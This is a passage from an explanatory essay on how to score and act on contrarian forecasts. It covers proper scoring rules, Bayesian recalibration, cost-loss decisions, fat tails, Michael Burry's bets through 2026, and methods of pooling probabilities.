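The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, of which only about 0.7 is predictable and the rest is unforeseeable bad luck. The perfect forecaster is therefore about 1.4 too low on them, while the extremist forecasts about 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high. The economists in Denrell and Fang's study showed much the same pattern.

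The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. When the researchers made the predictable part large enough, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme outcomes. But many of the events contrarians forecast, such as recessions and market crashes, are hard to predict.

Lerch and colleagues also compared four statistical models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, about a tenth of the total, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter. This makes little sense, since the models had more information about the current quarter.

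An evaluator can safely select questions by what the forecaster said, for instance by scoring only the contrarian's 20 calls, because anyone could have picked them out in advance. Selecting questions by what happened can distort the scores. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models on simulated worlds, did a version of this by selecting some questions according to the quantity the models had to forecast. The paper warns that such selection can, in principle, make a well-informed forecaster score worse than someone who always says 50%. In its data, correcting for the selection barely changed the ranking of the 24 models.

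### Giving more weight to extreme events

Someone who cares mostly about disasters might want to score all the questions but count the disasters more heavily. Multiplying the penalty whenever the event happens does this, but it makes a proper score improper. If events count ten times as much as non-events, a forecaster who believes the probability is p should report the q that minimises 10p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². That is q = 10p/(10p + 1 − p), so a forecaster who believes 5% should report 34%. On the 100 questions, someone who knew only the base rate could say 34% every time and get a total penalty of 32.8, against 45.4 for the consensus. If non-events have no weight, the best report is 100%, which recreates the forecaster's dilemma.

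Proper scores can emphasise extremes when the forecast is about a quantity, such as inflation. A full probability forecast for inflation includes the probability that it will be above 3%, above 4%, above 5%, and so on. The threshold-weighted score adds up the Brier scores for these probabilities, with more weight on the high thresholds. The evaluator sets the weights in advance and applies them whatever inflation turns out to be, so a forecaster who gave high inflation too much probability scores worse in quiet years. A weighted sum of proper scores is still proper when the weights don't depend on the outcome.

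The censored likelihood score adapts the log score in a similar way. The evaluator chooses a threshold, say inflation of 5%. If inflation is higher, the score depends on the probability density the forecaster gave to the level that occurred. If it is lower, the score depends only on the total probability the forecaster gave to staying below 5%. The extremist in the simulation does much worse than the perfect forecaster under both methods. With all the weight on outcomes above 1.64, the threshold-weighted score is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

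*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) separates two things a score for extremes has to cover: whether the outcome crosses the threshold and how far beyond it goes. An earlier rule, the conditional likelihood score, covers only the second. Two forecasters who agreed about how bad a crash would be could get the same score even if one gave a crash 60% and the other gave it 0.1%. *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by censoring, which keeps the probability of crossing the threshold in the score. The procedure can adapt any strictly proper score, not only the log score. The Journal of the American Statistical Association published the work in January 2026, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Paper by Ramon de Punder, Cees Diks, Roger Laeven*.

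Lerch and colleagues found that a score focused on extremes is often no better at identifying who forecasts them well than a score that uses all the data. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the data, by a classic result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The difference between their total log scores makes this comparison, while a score that concentrates on extremes discards some of the evidence.

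They then designed a simulation to favour the weighted scores, with 100 observations and two forecasts that differed only for above-average outcomes. Some weighted scores helped when extremes were rare. When extremes were more common than a bell curve implies, the advantage disappeared as the threshold rose. If none of the 100 observations crosses the threshold, the forecaster who thought extremes less likely automatically gets the better score of this kind, so a contrarian who rightly warned of a one-in-300 disaster would probably lose.

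De Punder and colleagues report better results for censored scores in their own simulations. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that a test using the censored likelihood score is the most powerful one for data that record only what happens beyond the threshold. These findings don't really conflict with those of Lerch and colleagues. Censoring works well if an evaluator wants to ignore what happens short of the threshold, but that evidence is often useful, so the plain log score is the better default for a short record.

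These methods don't help with the 100 questions, since each event either happens or doesn't. MacKay suggests a different proper score for rare events such as earthquakes. Its penalty is q on every question, plus −ln q if the event happens. The best report is still p. On the running record, the consensus scores 0.200 and the contrarian 0.230, so the consensus still does better, though by less than under the other two scores.

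### Scores relative to the consensus

A raw score depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. Anyone who knows the base rate can match the consensus's 0.0475, which is much better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Comparing two people's scores is fairer when they answer the same questions. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) shows that, over enough questions, we can tell from the difference between their scores who estimates probabilities better, even though nobody ever learns the true probabilities.

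The Peer score used by Metaculus applies this idea. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Peer scores on any one question add to zero. If everyone gives an event 60% and it happens, nobody gains points. If everyone else gives it 5%, a forecaster who gives it 60% gains 248 points when it happens and loses 87 when it doesn't. Over the 100 questions, the contrarian would score about −666 points.

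A hit is worth more the surer the other forecasters were that the event would not happen. If they had given it only a 0.1% chance, the hit would earn 640 points under the relative log score, enough to offset about seven false alarms. Under a relative Brier score, it would still offset only a little more than two. The log score is therefore better for rewarding people who foresee what everyone else had ruled out. In an appendix, MacKay proposes another proper score, the "elliptical" score, which can also favour forecasters who correctly oppose the crowd.

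Relative scores also affect which questions people choose to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that, under a plain average Brier score, a forecaster with an average of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. The consensus's average of 0.0475 corresponds to a p of 5%. Someone with that average who knew that the events in the contrarian's 20 questions each had a 15% chance would expect to score 0.1275 on them, and so would do better to skip them, even though those are the questions on which the consensus most needs correcting.

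Scoring forecasters against the consensus removes this problem, because saying 15% when everyone else says 5% now brings an expected gain. But if the final score is an average, forecasters still have a reason to skip questions on which the crowd is nearly right. Sempere and Lawsen imagine a forecaster who knows for certain that an event won't happen when the crowd gives it a 5% chance. Saying 0% gains only 0.00125 on their scale, while good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by at least 0.05 a question, so answering would lower a good forecaster's average.

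Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them solves that problem but rewards people for answering as many questions as possible. The average of a crowd's forecasts is usually better than the typical member's forecast, so someone who copies it on every question will collect points without knowing anything. Metaculus often hides the crowd's forecast at first to prevent this. Researchers also have to decide how to score people who answer a question late. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which uses data from forecasting tournaments, gives forecasters the median score for the days before their first forecast and leaves out anyone who answered fewer than ten questions.

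Under any of these schemes, the contrarian in the running example has a perverse incentive to stop making calls. On the 80 questions without a call, the contrarian beats the consensus by 59 Peer points in total, even after missing two events. The 20 calls lose 725 points. The contrarian could therefore outscore the consensus by never making a call, but the consensus would lose a source of information. Public commentators usually do the opposite and publish only their calls. A relative score can still be used to judge those calls, since it compares each one with what others thought at the time.

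### What no score repairs

Scoring a forecast requires a probability, so an evaluator has to assign one to a warning like Michael Burry's that the S&P 500 "could" fall below 1,900. If the index stays above that level, reading "could" as 20% gives a Brier penalty of 0.04, while reading it as 60% gives 0.36, nine times as much.

A warning without a date can never be counted as a false alarm, and its chance of coming true grows with time. An event with a base rate of 5% a year has a 40% chance of happening within ten years and a 64% chance within twenty. A forecaster who can't name a date can still give a probability for each year. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) studies proper scores for such forecasts when the record stops before the event happens.

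Even when a question has a precise deadline, its scoring can reward forecasters for exaggerating the chance of a disaster that may happen early. Suppose a question is scheduled to stay open for two years but closes early if the event happens. The event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first year and can't happen later. If a website averages the daily scores only until the question closes, the first year makes up the whole score if the event happens but only half of it if it doesn't. A forecaster would then get the best expected score by saying 33% in the first year instead of 20%. Metaculus avoids this by continuing the average until the scheduled closing date and scoring the days after the event as zero.

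Missing forecasts can change which forecaster scores better. If ten of the contrarian's 17 false alarms were missing from the record, the contrarian would beat the consensus on the log score (0.193 to 0.215) and come close on the Brier score (0.0550 to 0.0525). People easily forget failed predictions, so an evaluator who compiles a record from memory or old newspapers could well miss that many.

Most contrarians have made too few checkable forecasts to distinguish skill from luck. MacKay considers a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off on events with a true probability of 50%. Over 100 questions, that forecaster has about a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%. MacKay once won a 64-match World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 points and concluded that the win was probably luck.

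*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that rare events can need even larger samples. The running record gives fairly good evidence that the contrarian's stated probabilities were worse than the consensus's, because the Brier gap of 0.038 is about twice its standard error. It is much harder to show that the calls contained useful information. If events really follow 15% of the contrarian's calls, a forecast of 15% would typically need about 200 unrelated calls to beat the consensus's 5% by two standard errors with the Brier score, or 150 with the log score. A commentator who made two such calls a year would need at least 75 years.

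## Can a forecaster who is usually wrong be worth acting on?

A forecaster who is wrong 85% of the time can still be worth acting on. The contrarian in the running example scores worse than the consensus, and it could take 75 years to prove that the calls contain any information, but people who hear a warning usually have to decide sooner than that. Whether they should act depends on how far the warning raises the probability of the event and how the cost of preparing compares with the loss.

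### What a call adds to the base rate

The contrarian made calls on 3 of the 5 questions where the event happened, or 60% of them. The contrarian also made calls on 17 of the 95 questions where it didn't, or about 18%. The likelihood ratio of a call is one share divided by the other:

(3/5) ÷ (17/95) ≈ 3.4

So the contrarian was 3.35 times as likely to make a call before an event as before a non-event. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds of the event by this ratio. A base rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 3.35 gives odds of 0.176, or a probability of 15%.

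The call triples the probability of the event, but the event is still unlikely. A listener who takes the 60% at face value overreacts badly, while one who ignores the call because the contrarian is "usually wrong" misses a threefold increase in risk.

The absence of a call is also informative. The contrarian made no call before 2 of the 5 events and 78 of the 95 non-events, a likelihood ratio of 0.49, so not making a call roughly halves the odds of an event and lowers its probability from 5% to 2.5%.

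If the contrarian separates events from non-events equally well on other subjects, the same ratio applies to other base rates. A call would raise a 1% risk to about 3% and a 30% risk to 59%. Raising a 5% risk to 50% would require a likelihood ratio of 19. To reach that ratio, a forecaster who caught 3 of the 5 events could raise only 3 false alarms on the other 95 questions, instead of 17.

A forecaster who always warns of disaster is equally likely to warn whether or not one is coming. The likelihood ratio of the warning is 1, so a 5% risk stays at 5%, however confident the forecaster sounds. The warnings can be informative only if the forecaster sometimes doesn't give them.

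### Correcting the stated probabilities

A listener can recalibrate the contrarian's forecasts instead of discarding them, by reading every "60%" as 15% and every "2%" as 2.5%. The table compares the results on the 100 questions. Its last row uses a more cautious correction, explained below.

| Forecast | On the 20 calls | On the other 80 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian, as stated | 60% | 2% | 0.0855 | 0.265 |
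| Consensus | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| Contrarian, recalibrated | 15% | 2.5% | 0.0450 | 0.178 |
| Contrarian, cautiously recalibrated | 10% | 3% | 0.0455 | 0.181 |

After recalibration, the contrarian beats the consensus on both scores. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's *A General Framework for Forecast Verification* (1987) helps to explain why. It shows that sorting a record by stated probability reveals calibration, while sorting the same record by outcome reveals discrimination. A listener can repair poor calibration by relabelling the forecasts. If the contrarian had said "purple" instead of "60%" on the same 20 questions, a listener with the full record would have learned just as much. But relabelling cannot help the consensus, because it gave the same answer every time.

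The improvement is less certain than it looks, because the table tests the correction on the same 100 questions used to derive it. A correction derived this way can never give a worse Brier score than the base rate on those questions. Even someone who picked 20 questions at random would appear to gain about 0.0005 on average. The contrarian gained 0.0025, five times as much, but that gain depends on three hits. With 3 hits in 20 calls, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 3% to 38%. A fair test would fix the correction now and apply it to the contrarian's next calls.

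Until then, it's sensible to move the estimate part of the way back to the base rate, which statisticians call shrinkage. A simple method is to pretend that the forecaster had already made some calls with ordinary results. Suppose the listener adds 20 imaginary calls at the base rate of 5%, which means one imaginary hit:

(3 + 1) ÷ (20 + 20) = 10%

The same method turns the 2.5% for the other questions into 3%. On past data, the cautious version scores almost as well as the full correction, and it will do less harm if some of the hits were luck. The imaginary calls matter less as the record grows. A forecaster who had made one call and got it right would get an estimate of 9.5% rather than 100%, while one with 30 hits in 200 calls would get 14%, close to the raw rate of 15%.

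The right number of imaginary calls depends on how much we think skill varies among people who make such predictions. If hardly any are skilled, 20 is too few. The earlier calculation assumed that one caller in ten was skilled, and it gave the contrarian a 31% chance of being skilled. That implies about an 8% chance that the next call will come true, which is close to the 10% here and well below 15%.

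Both corrections also work only if the contrarian keeps forecasting in the same way. A forecaster who learns that listeners treat "60%" as 10% may start saying "90%", or may make twice as many calls to stay in the news. The old record would then be a poor guide to the new calls.

### When a call should change a decision

Suppose protection against an event costs C, whether or not the event happens, and prevents the whole loss L that the event would cause. Without protection, the average loss is pL, where p is the probability of the event. Protection is therefore worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model.

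If the event causes a loss of 100 and protection costs 10, the threshold for acting is 10%. Someone who relies on the consensus forecast of 5% never buys protection and loses 500 over the 100 questions. Buying it every time costs 1,000. Buying it only when the contrarian predicts the event costs 200 for the 20 calls, and the two events the contrarian missed cost another 200, for a total of 400. Following the contrarian therefore saves 100 compared with following the consensus, even though 17 of the 20 precautions were unnecessary.

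The contrarian's value depends heavily on the price of protection.

| Cost of protection | Never protect | Always protect | Protect on calls | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 220 | Always |
| 4 | 500 | 400 | 280 | On calls |
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 400 | On calls |
| 14 | 500 | 1,400 | 480 | On calls |
| 20 | 500 | 2,000 | 600 | Never |

A call can change a decision only if the threshold for acting lies between 2.5%, the probability of the event without a call, and 15%, the probability with one. If protection costs less than 2.5, as a cheap smoke alarm does, the listener should buy it even when the contrarian is silent. If it costs more than 15, as an emergency evacuation of a city does, a call isn't enough to justify it.

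A listener who took the contrarian's 60% literally would pay up to 60 for protection. At a price of 30, following the calls would cost 800, compared with 500 for doing nothing.

Even the saving in the main example depends on a single correct call. If the contrarian had been right twice instead of three times, following the calls would have cost 500, the same as never protecting. The cautious estimate of 10% also equals the threshold, so a careful listener has no strong reason to prefer either course.

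A listener in that position may still find a smaller precaution worthwhile. If a measure costs 2 and prevents a quarter of the loss, it saves 25 when the event happens, so it is worth taking when the event's probability is above 8%. The 5% base rate is below that threshold, but a call that raises the probability to 10% is enough to justify the measure. If a measure costs 10 and prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, and the same call no longer justifies it. Whether a weak warning is worth acting on therefore depends as much on the available precautions as on the forecaster.

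### When the size of the event matters more than its probability

In these examples, every event causes the same loss. Real crashes and wars vary enormously in size, and Nassim Taleb argues that this makes accuracy on yes-or-no questions a poor guide to how well someone will do in practice. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019; published in the International Journal of Forecasting, 2020), he tells a story about a trader whose boss asks whether the market will go up or down. The trader says "up", and the boss is furious to discover that the trader has bet on a fall.

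A trader can forecast that the market will rise and still reasonably bet on a fall. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. The best yes-or-no forecast is that it will rise, but the average outcome is a loss of 2.3%, so betting on a fall makes sense. Scoring only the trader's forecasts would not show whether the bets were good.

The gap between probability and payoff is widest for quantities with fat tails, where a few extreme cases account for much of the total. In one common kind of fat-tailed distribution, the chance of a loss bigger than K is roughly proportional to K^(−α). The smaller α is, the more slowly that chance declines as K grows. When a loss exceeds a high threshold K, its average size is about K × α/(α − 1). That is 1.5 times the threshold if α is 3, and 7.7 times if α is 1.15, the value in one of Taleb's illustrations. Under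 a bell curve, the ratio of average loss to threshold approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so if you know that a loss passed a high threshold, you know roughly how big it was.

Taleb says there is no "typical" collapse or disaster when tails are fat. A bet that pays a fixed sum if a collapse occurs is therefore a bad substitute for insurance. He compares it to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

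Philip Tetlock accepts much of this. He and Taleb agree in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) that yes-or-no questions poorly match most real risks, which are much more vulnerable to extreme events and model errors.

However, very large stakes are a reason for standing precautions, and they make a particular person's warnings more useful only when protection is too expensive to keep in place all the time. Suppose that protection in the earlier decision still costs 10 and covers the whole loss, but 100 is now only the smallest loss the event can cause. With an α of 1.15, the average loss is about 767, and the threshold for protecting falls from 10% to 1.3%, below even the 2.5% chance of an event when the contrarian is silent. Always protecting would cost 1,000, compared with about 1,730 for protecting only on the contrarian's calls and 3,830 for never protecting.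 The listener should therefore buy protection permanently and needn't follow the contrarian at all.

Fat tails also don't show that a contrarian knows how bad the event will be. The 100 questions test only whether events happened. Taleb even says that a yes-or-no forecasting record may be a "reverse indicator" of real performance in some conditions. That may be true of a trader who earns many small gains and ignores the risk of ruin, but a bad yes-or-no record isn't by itself a reason to trust someone.

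### The argument from venture capital

Most start-ups that venture capitalists fund never repay the investment, but a few return so much that the fund can still do well. Taleb similarly argues in an essay for Edge, an online magazine, that a publisher may be right to accept a book that will very probably flop, because it has a small chance of enormous success. He also notes that an option to buy or sell shares can be attractive even if it has less than one chance in 1,000 of paying off.

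Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, applied this reasoning to charity in 2016. Its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, wrote in *Hits-based Giving* that the foundation would consider projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if the expected benefit was large enough. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries.

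In the running example, suppose a betting market agrees with the consensus and pays back $20 for every $1 staked if the event happens. A gambler who stakes $1 on each of the contrarian's 20 calls spends $20 and collects $60 from the three that come true. The gambler triples the money despite losing 85% of the bets, because the calls come true 15% of the time and the market price implies only a 5% chance. If the price implied 15%, the same bets would break even. To profit, a bettor has to be right more often than the price implies, which can be much less than half the time.

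The gambler also has to know the true hit rate to decide how much to stake, even when the payoffs are large. The Kelly criterion, a formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, gives the share of the gambler's money to bet on each call as p − (1 − p)/b, where p is the probability of winning and b is the profit on a winning $1 bet, here $19. At a probability of 15%, the share is 10.5%, and a gambler who started with $100,000 and got 3 of 20 calls right would end with about $408,000. If the gambler believed the contrarian's 60%, the share would be 58%, and the same 20 calls would turn $100,000 into about $71.

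### Where the analogy fails

A venture capitalist or someone who buys an option can lose only the money invested, but someone who sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, can lose far more because a share price can rise without limit. A government that acts on a contrarian's warning may also face losses much larger than the price of the precaution. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. That warning came from mainstream officials, but an outsider's false alarm could do the same kind of damage.

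The danger is even greater when the contrarian dismisses a risk that everyone else takes seriously. Following that advice spares people the limited burden of taking precautions but exposes them to a loss that may have no limit, so the hits-based argument works against the contrarian. A society also can't make dozens of independent attempts at surviving a nuclear war, the way a venture capitalist can invest in dozens of companies.

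Small losses also add up. Suppose an investor spends 1% of a portfolio each year on protection that pays only in a crash, and the chance of a crash in any year is 5%. There is a 36% chance of going 20 years without a crash, and by then the protection would have used up about 18% of the portfolio. To break even on average, the protection has to return 20 times its cost in a crash. If the investor buys it only after calls that come true 15% of the time, it has to return a little under seven times its cost, or ten times at the more cautious 10%.

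The most serious problem is that a big enough promised payoff can seem to justify anything. The threshold C/L falls towards zero as L grows, so a forecaster can always defend a costly demand by describing a worse catastrophe. Taleb writes in an essay for Edge that when payoffs are this large, it is usually impossible to compute the probability. But if nobody can say anything about the probability, nobody can calculate the expected payoff, so it can't be used to argue for or against acting.

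If losses are fat-tailed, so that the chance of a loss bigger than K is proportional to K^(−α), then a loss 1,000 times as large is less likely by a factor of 1,000^α. With an α of 2, that factor is a million, so the larger catastrophes contribute only a thousandth as much to the expected loss. With an α of 1.15, they contribute about a third as much. As long as α is above 1, a forecaster can't increase the expected loss from such events just by predicting a bigger disaster, because the probability falls faster than the size of the loss grows. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite and the calculation can't guide a decision. This is only a rough check, because nobody can measure α well for events that have never happened, but the forecaster should still explain why the extreme case is more likely than this pattern would suggest.

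A listener can also work out how probable the event would have to be to justify the proposed action. If that threshold is 8%, a forecaster's decent track record might support acting. If it's one in a billion, a record of a few dozen forecasts can't show whether the true probability is above or below it, so the decision has to rest on the forecaster's argument.

### Michael Burry's bets

In the years before 2008, Michael Burry bought credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default, on bonds backed by subprime mortgages. The most he could lose was the premiums, and the possible gain was many times larger. But he had to pay the premiums every year while the housing market held up. Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* describes how investors in Burry's fund tried to take their money out before the bet paid off, and he stopped them. If they had succeeded, he might have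 been right about the crash and still lost money.

His record since then is hard to quantify. If the dot-com and subprime bets count as hits, and the warnings of 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023 count as misses, he has 2 hits in 6. Adding the 20 imaginary calls from earlier gives an estimate of about 12%. This is generous to him because journalists remember him for his hits, but harsh because several of the misses had no date or probability. The 5% base rate is also arbitrary because the warnings don't define a crash. The calculation mainly shows that even a spectacular success establishes little when a forecaster has made so few calls.

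In November 2025, Michael Burry's fund, Scion Asset Management, disclosed a bet against two AI companies. It held put options on about 5 million shares in Palantir, a data-analysis company, and 1 million shares in Nvidia (Sherwood News, 2025). A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. The shares covered by the options were worth $912 million and $187 million, and some reports took those sums to be the size of the bet. According to Stocktwits' *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Mocks Media Over His Palantir Short Bet* (2025), Burry said the Palantir options had cost only $9.2 million, or $1.84 a share. They let him sell the shares for $50 each in 2027.

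Palantir traded at about $182 when the fund held these options, so the price would have to fall by more than 70% for them to be worth anything when they expired. If it fell to $25, they would pay $125 million, nearly 14 times what they cost. With that payoff, the bet would break even on average if it had about a 7% chance of succeeding. Burry could also sell the options early at a profit if the price fell part of the way. He could therefore have had good reason to buy them even if he thought a collapse was very unlikely. The purchase doesn't count as a forecast, and people who treated it as a confident prediction of a crash were assuming a probability he hadn't given.

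The bet had mixed results for months. *Here's How Michael Burry's Shorts Are Doing So Far in 2026* (Ehsan, 2026) found in February that Burry's Nvidia options were losing money but that his bet against the software company Oracle had gained. In April, Quartz (2026) reported that he was keeping his Palantir options and thought the shares were worth "well under $50", about 60% below their price that day. In *Trading Post Tuesday May 5, 2026*, Burry (2026) told his newsletter subscribers that the S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 had both closed at record highs. Anyone who had sold all their shares when the bet became public would have missed that rise.

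Then AI shares began to fall. Palantir dropped by 30% in June, and Friedrich (2026), in *Palantir*, reported that Burry was cashing in on his bet against the company. In October he moved most of his bets against individual companies into options on the Nasdaq 100 and on a fund of chipmakers. He doubled the Nasdaq position on 12 November. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Behold the Bull-Trap*, says Burry compared the index's peak on 6 October with its peak in March 2000, just before the dot-com crash. The new options would expire worthless unless the index fell by roughly another 20% by early 2027.

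He sold them less than two weeks later. The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry* (2026) reports that on 25 November he announced he had no Nasdaq options left and was, for the time being, betting almost entirely on rising prices, apart from options against Palantir and one other company. The Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20% below its October high that day. It was still well above the level at which the options bought on 12 November would have paid out at expiry, but a falling market raises the price of such options long before they expire. About a quarter of his portfolio was in cash, and 金融界's *大空头”突然转向！清仓纳指看跌期权、当前几乎全面做多 英伟达交易计划曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a good part of it came from profits on put options.

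Burry has made money from the fall in AI shares, but the crash he compared to 2000 hasn't happened. The Nasdaq 100 lost about four-fifths of its value after March 2000, whereas the S&P 500 stood at about 7,300 at the end of November 2026, higher than a year earlier. His profits are some evidence that he trades well, but much weaker evidence for his forecast, since he could make the same profits from a temporary fall. There is also no complete list of his positions to check. *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?* (Ren, 2025) describes his fund's decision to return its clients' money in November 2025, and Tiarsmith points out that Burry's own account is now the only source for his positions.

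His change of direction in November doesn't mean he has changed his mind about AI. He told subscribers that he planned to bet against Nvidia again when the mood improved and its shares approached $200. According to 凤凰网's *大空头”，削减空头仓位* (2026), another Chinese report, he said most put options had become expensive as the market fell. That left selling borrowed shares as the main way to bet on further falls, which he disliked because the possible losses were larger than the possible gains. The price of the bet had changed, so he, like Taleb's trader, held a position that seemed to contradict his forecast.

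Other investors had also moved closer to Burry's view. *Michael Burry Is Almost All Long* (Ehsan, 2026) describes an essay on AI companies' debts that Burry urged people to read. Its anonymous author used the price of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, to calculate that Oracle had about a 23% chance of defaulting within five years and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, about 61%. Such figures usually overstate the true risk, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for bearing it. Still, someone who now predicts trouble for CoreWeave is hardly a contrarian, and can't expect the returns available to those who predicted it when the insurance was cheap.

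Burry's followers face different risks than he does. He could lose no more than the $9.2 million he risked on Palantir options. Someone who sold when he wrote "Sell" in early 2023 and never bought back in would have missed a rise of roughly 80% in the S&P 500 by the end of November 2026. A follower could have limited the loss by selling a small part of a portfolio or buying a little protection, which is about as much as a call with a 10% or 15% chance of coming true can justify.

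## How should a contrarian's probability be combined with the consensus?

Suppose the contrarian gives a new event a 60% chance and the consensus gives it 5%. An opinion pool is a formula that merges several probabilities into one. Reasonable-looking pools give answers from about 2% to 60% here, because they rest on different assumptions about what the forecasters know.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

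The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. If the contrarian says c, the consensus says m, and the contrarian's weight is w, the pooled probability is:

wc + (1 − w)m

The log-odds pool averages the logarithms of the odds and then converts the result back into a probability:

log-odds = w ln(c/(1 − c)) + (1 − w) ln(m/(1 − m))

A 60% forecast has log-odds of 0.41 and a 5% forecast has log-odds of −2.94. Their midpoint is −1.27, or a probability of 22%. The table also shows the result when the consensus is 0.1% instead of 5%.

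| Consensus | Contrarian's weight | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 32.5% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.2% |

Lowering the consensus from unlikely to nearly impossible barely changes the linear pool but greatly changes the log-odds pool. One near-zero forecast can therefore override the rest in a log-odds pool. If nine people say 60% and a tenth says one in a million, the linear pool gives 54% and the log-odds pool gives 27%. If the tenth person says exactly 0%, the log-odds pool gives 0% whatever the others say. A contrarian can exploit this too. If the consensus is 5% and a contrarian claims to be 99.9999% sure, an equal-weight log-odds pool would give 99.6%. Anyone who uses this pool should therefore cap extreme forecasts first.

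*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work as showing that linear pooling suits forecasters whose information overlaps and log-odds pooling suits those with independent information. If two people have read the same evidence and reached different conclusions, the listener mainly needs to know whom to believe. If the contrarian's number and the consensus each have a 50% chance of being the right one, the probability of the event is 32.5%, exactly what the linear pool gives. The earlier estimate that the contrarian's next call had about an 8% chance of coming true was also a linear pool, with a 31% weight on a skilled caller's 15% hit rate and a 69% weight on the 5% base rate.

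Averaging forecasts doesn't account for how independent evidence accumulates. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds an independent clue that raises their probability to 70%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 2.33, which is the same as adding to the log-odds, so someone who had both clues would say 84%. Both pools would give only 70%, because they average the two forecasts.

### Extremizing

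To correct for this, forecasters often extremize a pool, which means moving it from 50% towards 0 or 100%. The usual method multiplies the pool's log-odds by a number greater than 1. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main research. Satopää and colleagues (2014) developed a simple model in which a single number controls how far to move the pool. Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons why moving it can help. First, each person has only part of the evidence, so the combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them has. Second, errors near the ends of the probability scale pull the average towards the middle. If the right answer is 98%, a forecast can be far too low but can't be more than two points too high.

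*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, within its own model, that pushing an averaged forecast slightly outward (extremizing it) is more likely to improve it than to harm it. However, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), a superforecaster team's average forecast often needs little or no extremizing. The team members' forecasts already agree closely and are probably near the best that their combined information allows.

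Extremizing usually makes the pooled forecast worse when there is only one dissenter. The equal-weight log-odds pool of 22% is below 50%, so extremizing moves it further below the contrarian's 60%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 lowers it to 13%. If the contrarian has a weight of only 0.1, the same step lowers the pool from 6.9% to 2.0%. That is below the consensus of 5%, so the contrarian's warning leaves the listener less worried than the consensus alone would.

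That result is absurd if the warning contains any information, and it happens because the method treats 50% as the starting point. A better starting point for rare events is the base rate. If two forecasters start from the same base rate and have independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives:

pooled odds = contrarian's odds × consensus odds ÷ base-rate odds

With a base rate of 5%, a consensus of 5% means the other forecasters have found no evidence either way. The consensus odds and base-rate odds cancel, which leaves the contrarian's 60%. With a base rate of 50%, the same two forecasts would combine to 7.3%, because a consensus of 5% would be strong evidence against the event. With a base rate of 2%, the two forecasts would reflect separate evidence for the event, and the combined probability would be 79%, higher than either forecast.

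The formula assumes that both forecasters report well-calibrated probabilities, and the contrarian doesn't. If 15% replaces the 60%, the formula gives 15%.

### Medians and trimming

When the consensus comes from a panel, the listener can add the contrarian's forecast to the panel's. Suppose 19 people say 5% and the contrarian says 60%. The average is 7.75%, but the median, the middle forecast, is 5%. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest few forecasts before averaging, also gives 5%.

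Both methods protect well against cranks and typing errors. The median wouldn't move even if the contrarian said 99%. But a lone dissenter then has no influence, however good their record. On the 100 questions, such a median would match the consensus every time and get the same Brier score of 0.0475.

Other methods use the information in outlying forecasts. According to the University of York's *Forecasting and the wisdom of crowds*, Philip Tetlock, the data scientist Ville Satopää and a colleague at York developed a "skew-adjusted extremized mean" that identifies small groups of especially well-informed forecasters. A few high forecasts above a cluster of low ones may mean that some people know something the others don't. But if there is only one high forecast, the listener can't tell from the shape of the distribution whether it came from a well-informed person or a crank, and needs the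 forecaster's track record.

### Correct the forecast before pooling it

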